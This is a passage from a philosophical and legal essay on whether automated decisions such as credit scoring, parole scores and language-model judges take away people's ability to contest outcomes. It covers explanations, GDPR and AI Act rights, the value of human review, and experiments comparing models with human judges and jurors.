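Counterfactual explanations are least helpful when a decision rests on a plain mistake in a record or calculation. A bank's system refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because it calculates that her debts are too high for her income. Someone may have mistyped a number, the figures may be out of date, or the system may use the wrong formula for the ratio. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain level, she can work out that hers is already below it. If it tells her something else, such as how much larger a deposit she would have needed, she learns nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote propose that the bank show her the record and ask whether it is right. This would have helped Nadia immediately. A wrong formula is harder to catch this way, unless the bank also shows Aisha the ratio it calculated.

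Other kinds of explanation can also be wrong. Methods such as Shapley values and LIME estimate how much each fact contributed to the output of a model too complex to follow step by step. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, Douglas (2025) argues that these estimates are too unreliable to show that a decision was unfair or to justify overturning it. He would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to read, and would not automate predictions about what people will do, such as whether they will repay a loan. His criticism applies less to a counterfactual explanation, because the bank can check it by running the model on the altered record. The bank's letter to Nadia was accurate but didn't include the fact she needed.

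### Letting people test their own alternatives

Huang and Grote propose letting a person try a limited number of her own alternatives on the model to see what it would have decided, instead of giving her one explanation that the institution has chosen. They call this a "multi-shot" approach. Nadia could ask what would have happened with no missed payments. If she learned that the bank would have approved her, she would know that the entry was the reason she was refused, and she could find the bank statement. Helen could ask the same question and learn that she would have failed anyway, which might spare her an appeal.

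The number of questions a person can ask has to be limited because the answers reveal a lot. If the bank's system returned scores, Nadia could work out the whole formula from four of them, one for her real details and one for each of the three facts with only that fact changed. Yes-or-no answers would reveal less, though enough of them could still expose a company's model or sensitive information about the people whose records were used to build it. But a tighter limit makes a person less likely to find what she needs, and Huang and Grote would let the number depend on what is at stake.

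She also has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about his own life but not which part of it is causing the pain. A doctor can find out by asking the right questions. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but may not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore propose providing case workers who know the law, the model and previous cases, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. Institutions could also publish a summary of the facts that most affect the model's decisions on average, so that people wouldn't waste questions on the rest.

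The case workers partly answer a doubt that Grote and Paulo raised in 2025. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argued that few people can make real use of an explanation of an algorithm, because interpreting it correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people don't have. Counterfactual explanations looked like an exception, because even children learn to think about what would have happened otherwise. Huang and Grote conclude that the exception mostly holds for recourse. Anyone can understand "£12,000 more income", but recognising that a statement about veganism is evidence of a mistake is harder.

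How much this doubt matters depends on the error. It is serious for people in Yaojun's position and for many victims of discrimination, but it matters little in Nadia's case, because she needs no statistics to know that she paid a bill on time. Her obstacle was that nobody showed her the entry.

Letting people question a model also has drawbacks. Case workers must be paid, companies want to protect their secrets, and people who understand a model can game it. Huang and Grote admit that people who are already well off will find this easiest. They present their scheme as a pragmatic suggestion and leave open how much institutions should have to spend on it.

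### What the law gives people in December 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains that a company may still automate such a decision if the person consents or if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person. The company must then provide the safeguards that the CJEU noted in OQ's case, including human intervention. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions if that law includes suitable safeguards.

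These rights would mean little if a company could avoid them by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produced. The CJEU made this harder in OQ's case by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision when lenders rely on it heavily. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company breaks the law by making a forbidden decision even if the person never objects. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to work for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and found automated decisions in several of their practices, including assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating the accounts of drivers whom the system suspected of fraud.

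The GDPR also gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what this means in a 2025 judgment about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated assessment. The court held that the customer is entitled to learn which of her data the agency used and how, in terms she can understand, and that a complicated formula alone is not enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

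So a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the law but, if Huang and Grote are right, still be of little use to someone who wants to contest the decision. The requirement to say which data were used is more helpful to a person in Nadia's position, since a list that included "missed payments: 1" would have alerted her.

Drivers have used these access rights to build a case. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that six Uber drivers asked for their data and information about how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose some of it.

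The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that could make this harder. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported in the same article, found that an employer might be able to refuse a request on the ground that the worker was collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The Commission also wanted to restructure Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that this change appeared to be gone from an early draft by the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. Article 22 remains unchanged for now. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has adopted its own, as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

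Britain has gone further. The law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl says in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* that from January 2026 the country no longer has a general right to a human decision. The new rules still let people contest a significant automated decision and ask for human intervention afterwards, so a British borrower like Nadia has lost more protection before the decision than after it.

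Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Douglas also discusses, adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation using an AI system to explain clearly what part the system played in a decision about her and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover these, because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 does not give her a right to a new decision or to a human reviewer.

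It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth, so, read literally, the right already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right does not cover any system yet. Older systems may remain exempt for longer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act covers a high-risk system already in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Someone whom a bank refuses in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

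Many other governments have endorsed something similar in principle. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. All those it counts cover most of the world's population. The endorsements come in guidelines on AI ethics, so people can't necessarily enforce them in court.

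The same paper distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision and have a human review it from a right to opt out and have a human decide from the start. Some proposals go further and exclude machines from certain decisions. Opting out would suit an applicant who wants to explain something the model cannot record. It would not help Helen if the human had to use the same formula. The paper also warns that it can be hard to tell whether a human or an AI system made a decision, and that mixed deciders will make it harder. A loan officer who sees the model's score before she reads the application is already a mixed decider.

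### Whether human review works

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the reasons people have given for the right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He still thinks people should be protected. But he thinks the law has concentrated too much on putting a human "in the loop", the process that produces each decision, and should look for other ways to involve people before, after and above it. He told Oxford's law faculty that a human in the loop often doesn't protect anyone from bias or error.

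Others have reached similar conclusions. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, borrows the phrase "warm bodies" for reviewers who are present but contribute nothing. The Social Science Research Council, discussing American laws that require a human in the loop, cites a researcher who calls the practice "procedural theater".

Lyons and colleagues found that official guidance on the GDPR calls for the organisation that made a decision to review it internally, but doesn't specify what the review must involve. They also analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The companies, universities, public bodies and individuals who wrote them disagreed about what contestability is, but generally treated it as a protection for individuals that needs the same processes as contesting a human decision. If they are right, an institution that automates its decisions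 but keeps its old appeals process takes away little of a person's ability to contest them, provided she can still find out what to appeal against.

Appeals may not work well, however. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users whose platforms moderated posts with a mixture of software and staff. Some platforms had no review process. Of the 230 users who appealed, many had difficulties, such as finding no instructions for starting an appeal or getting no reply to one. The AI Now Institute found that agencies in American states that used algorithms sometimes failed even to tell people about a decision, so those people couldn't contest it.

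From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's group, but in a 2019 report for AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, Jędrzej Niklas wrote that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

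A low figure like this doesn't prove that the clerks were failing, since a program that was nearly always right would also need few corrections. But the reported reasons concerned the clerks' working conditions and assumptions, not the quality of the program's results. The Polish clerks were also checking cases as they came in. Appeals come from people who think something went wrong, so a reviewer who hears them would probably change more decisions.

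Frequent changes would not be a good sign in themselves either. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the system's advice when following it would help most. He thinks that decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit themselves in advance to deferring to the AI.

That is a good argument against letting officials overrule a model on a hunch. It is weaker against an appeal in which the person brings information that the model didn't have. The reviewer who looks at Nadia's bank statement only needs to see that the payment arrived on time, correct the entry and run the formula again, which she can do without being better than the model at predicting who will repay. Himmelreich's argument is stronger in Yaojun's case, where the reviewer has to judge whether someone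 who claims to be an exception really is one.

Some of what reviewers do could happen earlier. If a bank asked applicants to check their records before it scored them, it would catch mistakes like Nadia's without an appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe a broader version of this idea, which the legal scholar Marco Almada calls "contestability by design". He proposes that a representative group of the people affected help design the system. This might give borrowers as a group some say in whether missed payments should lower a score by 15 points, which recourse never does. Each borrower would still have only a small say, and the formula would already be fixed when she applied.

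Whether a review can help Helen depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. Suppose that the two payments she really did miss were due while she was in hospital. The formula doesn't take this into account, so a reviewer who can only correct entries and recalculate has to refuse her, even if he listens to her explanation and sympathises. If the bank lets him make exceptions, her explanation can influence the decision in a way it couldn't when the scoring model decided alone.

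## Does it matter to the person's agency that the decider is not human?

A human reviewer who has to follow the bank's formula can do no more with Helen's explanation than the formula can. This is a problem for the objection's second premise, that a machine cannot take up a response, because the premise depends on human deciders having something that machines lack. Much of what people miss when a machine decides their case is absent only because of how an institution designed the process.

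### What the design leaves out

Scoring models often have no way to receive new facts. The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, did not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The program had flagged her by mistake, and the error came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into the result. Taylor could have cleared it up herself, but the program had no way to receive information from her.

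A scoring model also has no discretion to make exceptions, and its decisions come without reasons unless someone adds an explanation. But an institution can fix each of these defects and still let the machine decide. Helen's bank could ask applicants whether they were in hospital when they missed a payment, and have the formula ignore payments missed for that reason. It could also print the points for each entry on the refusal letter.

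Human deciders can have the same defects. Huq points out that American trial judges often rule on objections to evidence without explaining themselves, and that the Supreme Court typically gives no reason for declining to hear a case. He also doubts that machines are generally harder to understand than people. Nobody can look into a loan officer's mind, and people often can't explain how they reached a conclusion. Courts deal with this by questioning witnesses and requiring records, and Huq thinks experts can examine a program in comparable ways.

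So if all machines lack something that matters, they must lack it even when they can receive new facts, make exceptions and give reasons.

### Three grounds for a right to a human decision

The lecture on OxTalks considers whether a right to a human decision could be based on human dignity, on the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, or on democratic values.

Lawmakers often appeal to dignity. According to the legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), they object that algorithms have no empathy and deal with people's "data shadows" instead of the people themselves. A human decision can offend dignity too. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked plane, because this would treat the people on board as objects, even though a minister would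 have given the order. Huq adds that the word "dignity" is too vague to settle much by itself, and cites a survey that found that the US Supreme Court has used it in five senses.

A scoring model does lack the grasp of moral reasons that this argument appeals to. Deciding whether Helen's time in hospital excuses her missed payments requires some idea of why illness is an excuse. A formula that ignores payments missed in hospital gets her case right, but only because its designer understood why. If she had missed them while nursing a dying parent, the formula would count them against her, while a person who understood why illness is an excuse would probably see that this excuse is just as good.

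Democratic values are harder to connect with the person a decision concerns. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat argues that automated decisions move deliberation further from ordinary people, who then get less practice at making moral and political choices. Jurors and others who would otherwise have decided lose that practice, but a defendant loses it only as a citizen who might one day serve on a jury.

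The speaker in the Oxford lecture thinks such a right is hard to justify, though not impossible, and may commit its supporters to more than they expect. For example, if the right is based on a person's claim to have somebody consider the moral reasons in her case, then an official who applies a rule mechanically also violates it, and much ordinary administration would have to stop.

### Huq's case against a general right

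Huq examines these and other grounds and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision. He focuses most on participation, which comes closest to what critics mean by agency.

Some people think that taking part in a decision about oneself is valuable whatever the result. Huq looks for this idea in American law and finds it most clearly in criminal defendants' constitutional right to choose a lawyer or represent themselves. But most defendants let a lawyer speak for them, and those who represent themselves have to follow formal rules they may not understand. He infers that the law protects a defendant's choice of who acts for her rather than personal involvement for its own sake.

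Huq's example of a defendant whose lawyer speaks for her is a weaker argument about voice than it seems. It implies that she need not speak for herself, but her lawyer still puts her side to a judge who has to consider it. The example therefore leaves open whether the listener has to be human.

Huq also questions whether human deciders treat people with more dignity. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who gives her a few minutes and takes a dislike to her. A machine won't dislike her, and she may find it less humiliating. Huq mentions that users of Woebot, a therapy program, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Woebot has no power to refuse them anything, so this is only slight evidence about machines that do. He suspects that the wish for a human is partly habit, and that the next generation may not share it.

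Some people want a human decider because they hope for mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That reply works against a claimed right to a human decision, but not against the complaint that a person has lost a chance at mercy. A parole board might release a prisoner out of compassion even when it has no duty to. The prisoner has some influence over that decision and loses it when a score replaces the board.

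Huq then considers the more practical reason for participation, that people know things about their own cases. He grants that this would have helped Catherine Taylor, but he thinks a right to a human decision would do more harm than good. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Other research found that probation officers predicted reoffending less accurately when they overrode a risk assessment.

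Huq thinks that limiting human review to people who appeal would not solve the problem. Wealthier and better educated people are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. Some would lie, and the reviewer couldn't always tell. Each undeserving applicant who won might take a benefit from someone who needed it. Huq would rather test the whole system and correct its data, which could help everyone in Taylor's position, including those who never complain.

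These are serious reasons for an institution to be careful about human review, but they concern the number of mistakes. A system that makes fewer mistakes may be better for the people it decides about as a group and still leave each of them with less say. Someone who objects to losing her agency can accept all of Huq's evidence about accuracy and still object, but she then has to explain why her say is worth the extra mistakes that other people will suffer.

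One of his arguments bears directly on agency. He writes that a chance to give reasons matters only if the reasons have some likelihood of influencing the result. Where the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, as a speed limit does, nothing else a person says can count. Even when a law tells officials to judge something open-ended, such as whether a defendant is dangerous, they may decide so many cases that in practice they consider only a fixed list of facts. A human decider would then add very little. This is a legal version of the futility objection, and it applies only to people who want to change the result.

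The legal philosopher T. R. S. Allan holds that the law has a moral claim to a person's allegiance because it lets her take part as a responsible and equal citizen. Huq is not persuaded that a state must involve people personally to be legitimate, but he admits that he lacks a complete answer to Allan, and he offers no alternative theory of legitimacy. Allan's view connects the democratic argument to the person the decision concerns, which Bhorat's version does not.

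Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The machine would have to use sound data and meet standards of performance, privacy and equality. A person could enforce this right in court against a faulty system, but it might not help her if a sound system was wrong about her.

Huq also limits his conclusion, because he thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, which covers much of what courts do. He counts bail and parole as predictions, so he would allow machines there. But a parole board may consider whether a prisoner has served long enough as well as whether he will reoffend, and the first question is an ethical one that, by Huq's own limit, a machine should not decide.

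### Someone to answer the demand

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall gives a more precise account of what a person might lose when nobody decides her case. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on another person's foot. The person in pain could try to make him feel sorry for her and want her pain to stop. That would give him a reason to move, but anyone able to stop the pain would have the same reason. Or she could demand that he get off her foot. The demand gives him a different kind of reason, which depends on her authority to make claims on him and on his being accountable to her.

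Darwall argues that someone who makes a demand presupposes that the person receiving it can recognise her authority, act on the demand because of that authority, and hold himself responsible if he doesn't. A demand therefore differs from a threat or a trick, which is just a way to get someone to behave in a certain way.

Contesting a decision is a demand in this sense. When Nadia insists that the bank withdraw its refusal, she claims that the bank owes her a correct decision. If she instead types a new number into a web form and the scoring model approves her, she has influenced the result without holding anyone to account.

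Delegating the decision to a program does not by itself leave Nadia without someone to hold to account. The bank's managers chose to use the formula, and she can demand that they justify it, correct her record or pay her compensation. A court can make them answer.

It can make that person hard to find, though. When OQ asked SCHUFA about the score behind her loan refusal, SCHUFA told her that its clients made the actual decisions. If the lender had replied that it relied on the score, each company would have referred her to the other.

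The people behind a program also can't answer every question about its decisions. The bank's managers can explain why missed payments cost 15 points. But if Nadia asks why they judged her unreliable, they would have to say that they didn't, because none of them had ever thought about her. Whether the program has deprived her of an answer depends on who would have decided her case without it. The Louisiana board members who released Alonzo Allen had formed a view of him and could have defended it. A clerk who applied the bank's formula by hand could have said no more about Nadia than the managers can.

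When a language model makes a decision about a person, it can produce an answer to her question about herself. On Darwall's account that isn't enough, because the system would also have to be accountable to her, and it is unclear what holding it accountable would involve. It can apologise, but it has no money to compensate her with and no job to lose. Until someone settles how to hold the system accountable, her demand has to go to the institution that uses it.

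### The symmetry thesis

The philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen deny that automated decisions are morally special as such, a view they call the *symmetry thesis*. In their view, whether a decision is objectionable depends on which decision it is and how well someone can justify it, and the same standard applies to people and machines. They were writing mainly about medicine and the right to an explanation.

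One argument is that no decision is purely automated. In a hospital, for example, engineers choose the system's data and thresholds, a company sells it, and managers decide to use it. On this view, decisions are more accurately called "dominantly" human or "dominantly" automated. Another argument is that people gladly let machines choose their music and plan their routes, so a machine's involvement can't be objectionable in itself.

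Jongepier and Keymolen's main example concerns a higher-stakes decision. An overworked doctor with no empathy phones a patient to say she has a heart problem and needs surgery, and explains nothing. They see no reason to think this is any better than the same diagnosis from a machine, since the patient lacks an explanation in both cases.

On their account, she lacks part of what she needs for *deliberative agency*, the ability to form judgements and act on plans for reasons of her own. She can't sensibly decide whether to have the operation if she doesn't know why the doctor recommends it. They compare withholding an explanation to lying, since both can stop a person from really choosing what she does. She has a right to an explanation if the matter is important to her life and some person or institution is responsible for giving her the information. The explanation has to state the reasons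 for the recommendation. Describing what caused it, such as how a program processed her scan, would not be enough.

They are right that a closed human decider can leave a person with as little agency as a closed machine does. Their point about engineers and managers does less to answer the objection. Huq also stresses how much human work goes into every system, but concludes that people who demand a human decision care about when the human is involved. They want someone to consider the case after the machine has dealt with it, so an engineer's earlier work on the settings does little to satisfy them.

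The example of the doctor also leaves out that the patient can ring back, ask again or reproach him for his manner, and he might relent. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, says in a published conversation with the law professor Nancy Rapoport (Norton and Rapoport (2025)) that she tries to keep an open mind and has been surprised by how often she expected to rule one way but ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. This is one judge's recollection, not a measurement, but it describes how someone who is expected to lose before a human decider may still win. A scoring formula with no place for her argument excludes that possibility until somebody rewrites the formula.

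Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, offers another reply in a lecture reported in the Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026). When a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". His point resembles Darwall's. If the reasons don't settle the case, someone has to take responsibility for choosing, and the loser can argue with that person.

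Jongepier and Keymolen could accept these replies, since they deny only that automation is wrong in itself. Their thesis is about what institutions owe people, so a particular person may still have lost something when a machine replaced a human who would have listened.

### When the decider can read an argument

In 2022, Jongepier and Keymolen accepted that AI systems might one day explain decisions as well as people do, but called this science fiction for the time being. Language models now read arguments and write explanations in ordinary language. Some of the human deciders with whom machines are compared also use AI in their work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 American federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% had used AI for legal research.

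Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a model decides as judges do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. The experiment uses an appeal from a war crimes conviction, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Across four versions of the appeal, the defendant is either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it.

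Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy had no effect. Law students had responded in the same way. Judges, however, treated sympathetic defendants more favorably and were little affected by precedent. Posner and Saran rewrote their instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, but this didn't work. Posner said in his lecture that the pattern held in further experiments. In one about which state's law applied to a dispute, the models followed the rules consistently and made no errors, while human judges reached different results and sometimes made mistakes.

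If taking up a response means letting a relevant legal consideration change the result, GPT-4o did that better than the judges. A decision subject with the law on her side might prefer it. Someone like Helen, who wants an exception to a rule that goes against her, would do better with a decider who can be moved by her circumstances. Norton and Rapoport quote a passage in which Posner and Saran defend the judges because humans can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. But decision subjects can't rely on sympathy. The unsympathetic defendant in the experiment did worse for reasons that had nothing to do with the law.

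The experiment varied the law and the description of the defendant, but not what the defendant said. Wu (2026) tested the effect of defendants' statements in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, with 20 more recent models acting as jurors. Wu used a language model to write 500 disputed criminal cases, with defendants and jurors of varied backgrounds, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each simulated juror decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. The statements justified what the defendant had done, expressed remorse, appealed for sympathy or combined these. Wu compared the severity of the verdicts on a scale from 0 to 15.

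Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same. On average, the statement made verdicts harsher for 15 of the 20 models and milder for the other five, but these changes were small, at most about 0.6 points in either direction. Wu compares the models to human jurors, citing an experiment in which 66% to 75% of people kept their first impression of a case.

When the verdict didn't change, the model may have considered the defence and found it weak. Some of the changes may be chance, because the models' settings allowed slight variation between answers. Still, a defendant who spoke to most of these simulated jurors had a real chance of changing the verdict. That gave the defendant some influence, but few people would want it, because a change was somewhat more likely to make the verdict worse than better.

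### Being moved by reasons and being moved by wording

A statement can also change a result for the wrong reason, such as its emotional wording. Suppose Helen tells a language model that decides on loans that her payments fell due while she was in hospital, and it approves her loan. To test whether her reason led to the approval, the bank could resubmit her case with the same facts in plainer words. The result should stay the same. The bank could then keep her moving letter but change the dates so that she went into hospital a year after missing the payments. The model should no longer approve the loan, because the hospital stay would not explain the missed payments.

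A decider that passes both tests is sensitive to Helen's reason. If it fails them and approves whoever writes the better letter, she has some influence over the result, since she could hire a better writer, but the decider has not considered her side in any useful sense.

Current models pass such tests only in part. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simple criminal cases and changed the order of the evidence for and against the suspect. The order should not matter, but it clearly affected how guilty GPT-4o judged the suspect to be. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2. Rewriting the instructions did not reliably remove the effect. This is a reason to distrust the models, but it does not favor human judges, who are also susceptible to the order of evidence.

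Other irrelevant features have mixed effects. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models showed a weaker halo effect than people do, so one impressive trait did less to raise their assessment of someone's unrelated traits. But they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to judge someone's character more favorably because that person was wronged. A defendant facing a sympathetic victim might therefore do worse before a model than before a person.

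Researchers disagree about how stable models' interpretations of legal language are. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that they were unstable and differed from human judgements. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that different models gave similar answers even when the settings and prompt wording varied, and that people disagreed with each other much more than the models did. In data it cites, three models' answers were on average between 19.7 and 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer. A typical person's answers were 21 to 23 points from it, so the models were about as close to the average person as other people were. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about whether something was legally reasonable, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the human ones.

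The more favourable results make it less likely that trivial differences in phrasing would change a language model's decision. They don't show whether a good argument from the person concerned would change it, since a model could agree with the average person about what "reasonable" means and still never change its judgment of her case once it had made one.

Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. If they aren't, Helen could refute every reason in her refusal letter without changing the result. Posner sees a similar gap in human judging, since judges' published opinions don't always reveal why they decided as they did. But the bank can run Helen's case through the model again with one fact changed to see whether the stated reason made any difference. Nobody can run that test on a judge, because the judge will remember the first hearing.

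GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent, so the second premise is false if it means that no machine can let a response change the result for a relevant reason. It is still true of scoring models that have no input for the response. A defender could say that taking up a response requires understanding it as a moral reason, and that no experiment on verdicts can prove that a machine does this. But the premise would then be hard to use in an argument about agency. If a machine reliably responded to Helen's excuse as a fair-minded loan officer would, her words would affect the decision, even though she could still complain that nobody had understood her.

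### Where the discretion goes

When an institution delegates decisions to a machine, somebody still has to decide how much a missed payment, for example, matters. Huq describes how designers choose what the system will predict, which past cases it learns from and how to label them. Somebody also has to set the threshold for a decision. Huq argues that these choices answer the complaint that machines act without reasons, because people supplied the reasons when they built the system.

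He compares this to the legal difference between a rule and a standard. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, and drivers know it before they set out. A law requiring people to "drive reasonably" is a standard, and a court decides what it requires after hearing what a driver did. Replacing a parole board's judgement with a maximum score turns a standard into a rule. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes a related distinction that the legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman draw between "equitable justice", in which judges use discretion in individual cases, and "codified justice", in which officials routinely apply set procedures.

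Huq notes that making the choices early commits an institution to treating people alike and protects them from arbitrary treatment. A loan officer can't invent a new requirement because he dislikes an applicant's accent. But the people who make the choices will never meet the applicant. To influence them, she has to act before she knows she will need a loan, and probably as one of thousands of people with different interests. Calvin Alexander could not have argued about the effect of his score with the officials who told him he was ineligible, because the legislature had already settled it.

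A language model can respond to facts that nobody anticipated, so letting one decide moves some discretion back to the individual case. How it responds still depends on choices that other people made. John Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing which language model to use is now "an exercise of legal judgment". He works for a company that sells legal software, but Wu's results support him. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a defendant's statement made the verdict milder in 15% of cases and harsher in 5%, while with Qwen3, a Chinese model, the figures were 11% and 19%. An administrator choosing between the two would be deciding, perhaps unknowingly, whether speaking is likely to help defendants. Two companies can agree in their contract which model will settle their disputes, but a defendant or a loan applicant has no such bargaining power.

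Early choices are also harder to correct in light of later cases. Huq acknowledges that human deciders help the law to develop because they can respond to situations that a rule's writers did not foresee, although he thinks institutions could provide for this in other ways. Norton says that if a higher court's precedent on student debt forces her to rule against a borrower, she follows it, but she may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

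The borrower loses either way, but his argument has reached a court that could change the rule. A bank that uses a scoring model could offer a similar route by having someone read the explanations the formula can't take into account and revise the formula when enough of them are good. Helen still wouldn't get this loan, but a later applicant who missed payments while in hospital might.

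## Can a chance to respond have value when it could not have changed the result?

If telling a loan officer about her time in hospital would not have got Helen the loan, the futility objection implies that she loses no influence when a program replaces the officer. Whether that is right depends partly on why her words would have made no difference. People say that a response "could not have changed the result" in at least four situations, and the objection is stronger in some than in others.

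### Four meanings of futility

Sometimes a rule determines the result from facts that the person accepts. If the bank's officers must follow the formula, and Helen agrees that she missed two payments, nothing she says can get her the loan. An officer would also have refused her, so her complaint is against whoever wrote the formula. This holds only if she accepts the facts. Nadia's missed payment seemed beyond dispute only because the bank had never shown her the entry.

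In other cases the evidence makes a refusal nearly certain, but the decider can still decide otherwise. Suppose a parole board releases one in a hundred prisoners with a particular record. A hearing for such a prisoner isn't futile in the strict sense, though people may call it pointless, because something he says might persuade the board. A machine that refuses everyone with that record takes this small chance away from him. If he has ten years left to serve, a 1% chance of immediate release is worth about five weeks of freedom on average.

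A decision-maker may also have resolved to ignore whatever the person says, as some Louisiana board members reportedly did with anyone whose score was moderate or high. A prisoner who needed one of their votes already had no influence, so the score could not take it away, though he may still have had a right to an open-minded board. A board member's refusal to listen is also less permanent than a statute, because the member could have retired and the next prisoner with the same record would then have had a chance.

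Finally, it may become clear only afterwards that a hearing would have made no difference. Suppose a board refuses a prisoner without a hearing, and a reviewer later finds that his only witness would have testified against him and that he had nothing else to offer. He lost no influence, so the futility objection is true of him. But the board couldn't have known that when it decided, so it can't use the objection to defend its refusal to hear him.

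### Screening out hopeless cases

Institutions have to decide whom to hear before they know what people will say. Suppose prison officials save time by cancelling 8,000 parole hearings that they judge pointless. They are right in 99% of cases, but the other 80 people stay in prison when a hearing would have led the board to release them. Nobody can identify those 80 beforehand, because all 8,000 files looked hopeless to the officials.

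Nobody is likely to find out afterwards either, since the hearing that would have exposed the mistake never took place. The service could estimate its error rate by holding hearings for a random 400 of the 8,000, but this would help only the four or so people whose results changed.

Given what anyone knew at the time, each of the 8,000 lost a 1% chance of release. Someone with full knowledge would see that 80 of them lost a great deal and the other 7,920 lost no influence over the result. The futility objection is true of those 7,920, but the service can't identify them, so the only way to protect the 80 is to hear everyone. At two hours each, the hearings would take 16,000 hours, or 200 for each result that changes. Protecting the 80 is a good argument for a general right to respond if the stakes are high enough and the changes are mostly improvements.

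Now suppose the officials learn to sort the files better. In 6,000 of them, a statute rules out release because of facts the prisoner has confirmed, and all 80 mistakes are among the other 2,000. Hearing only those 2,000 would take 4,000 hours and cover all 80 mistakes. The argument for hearing the 6,000 no longer applies, because it depended on the possibility of a mistake. If a machine decides those 6,000 cases, it takes no influence from anyone. A defender of hearings who thinks these prisoners still lose something needs a different reason.

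### Galligan's case for judging hearings by their results

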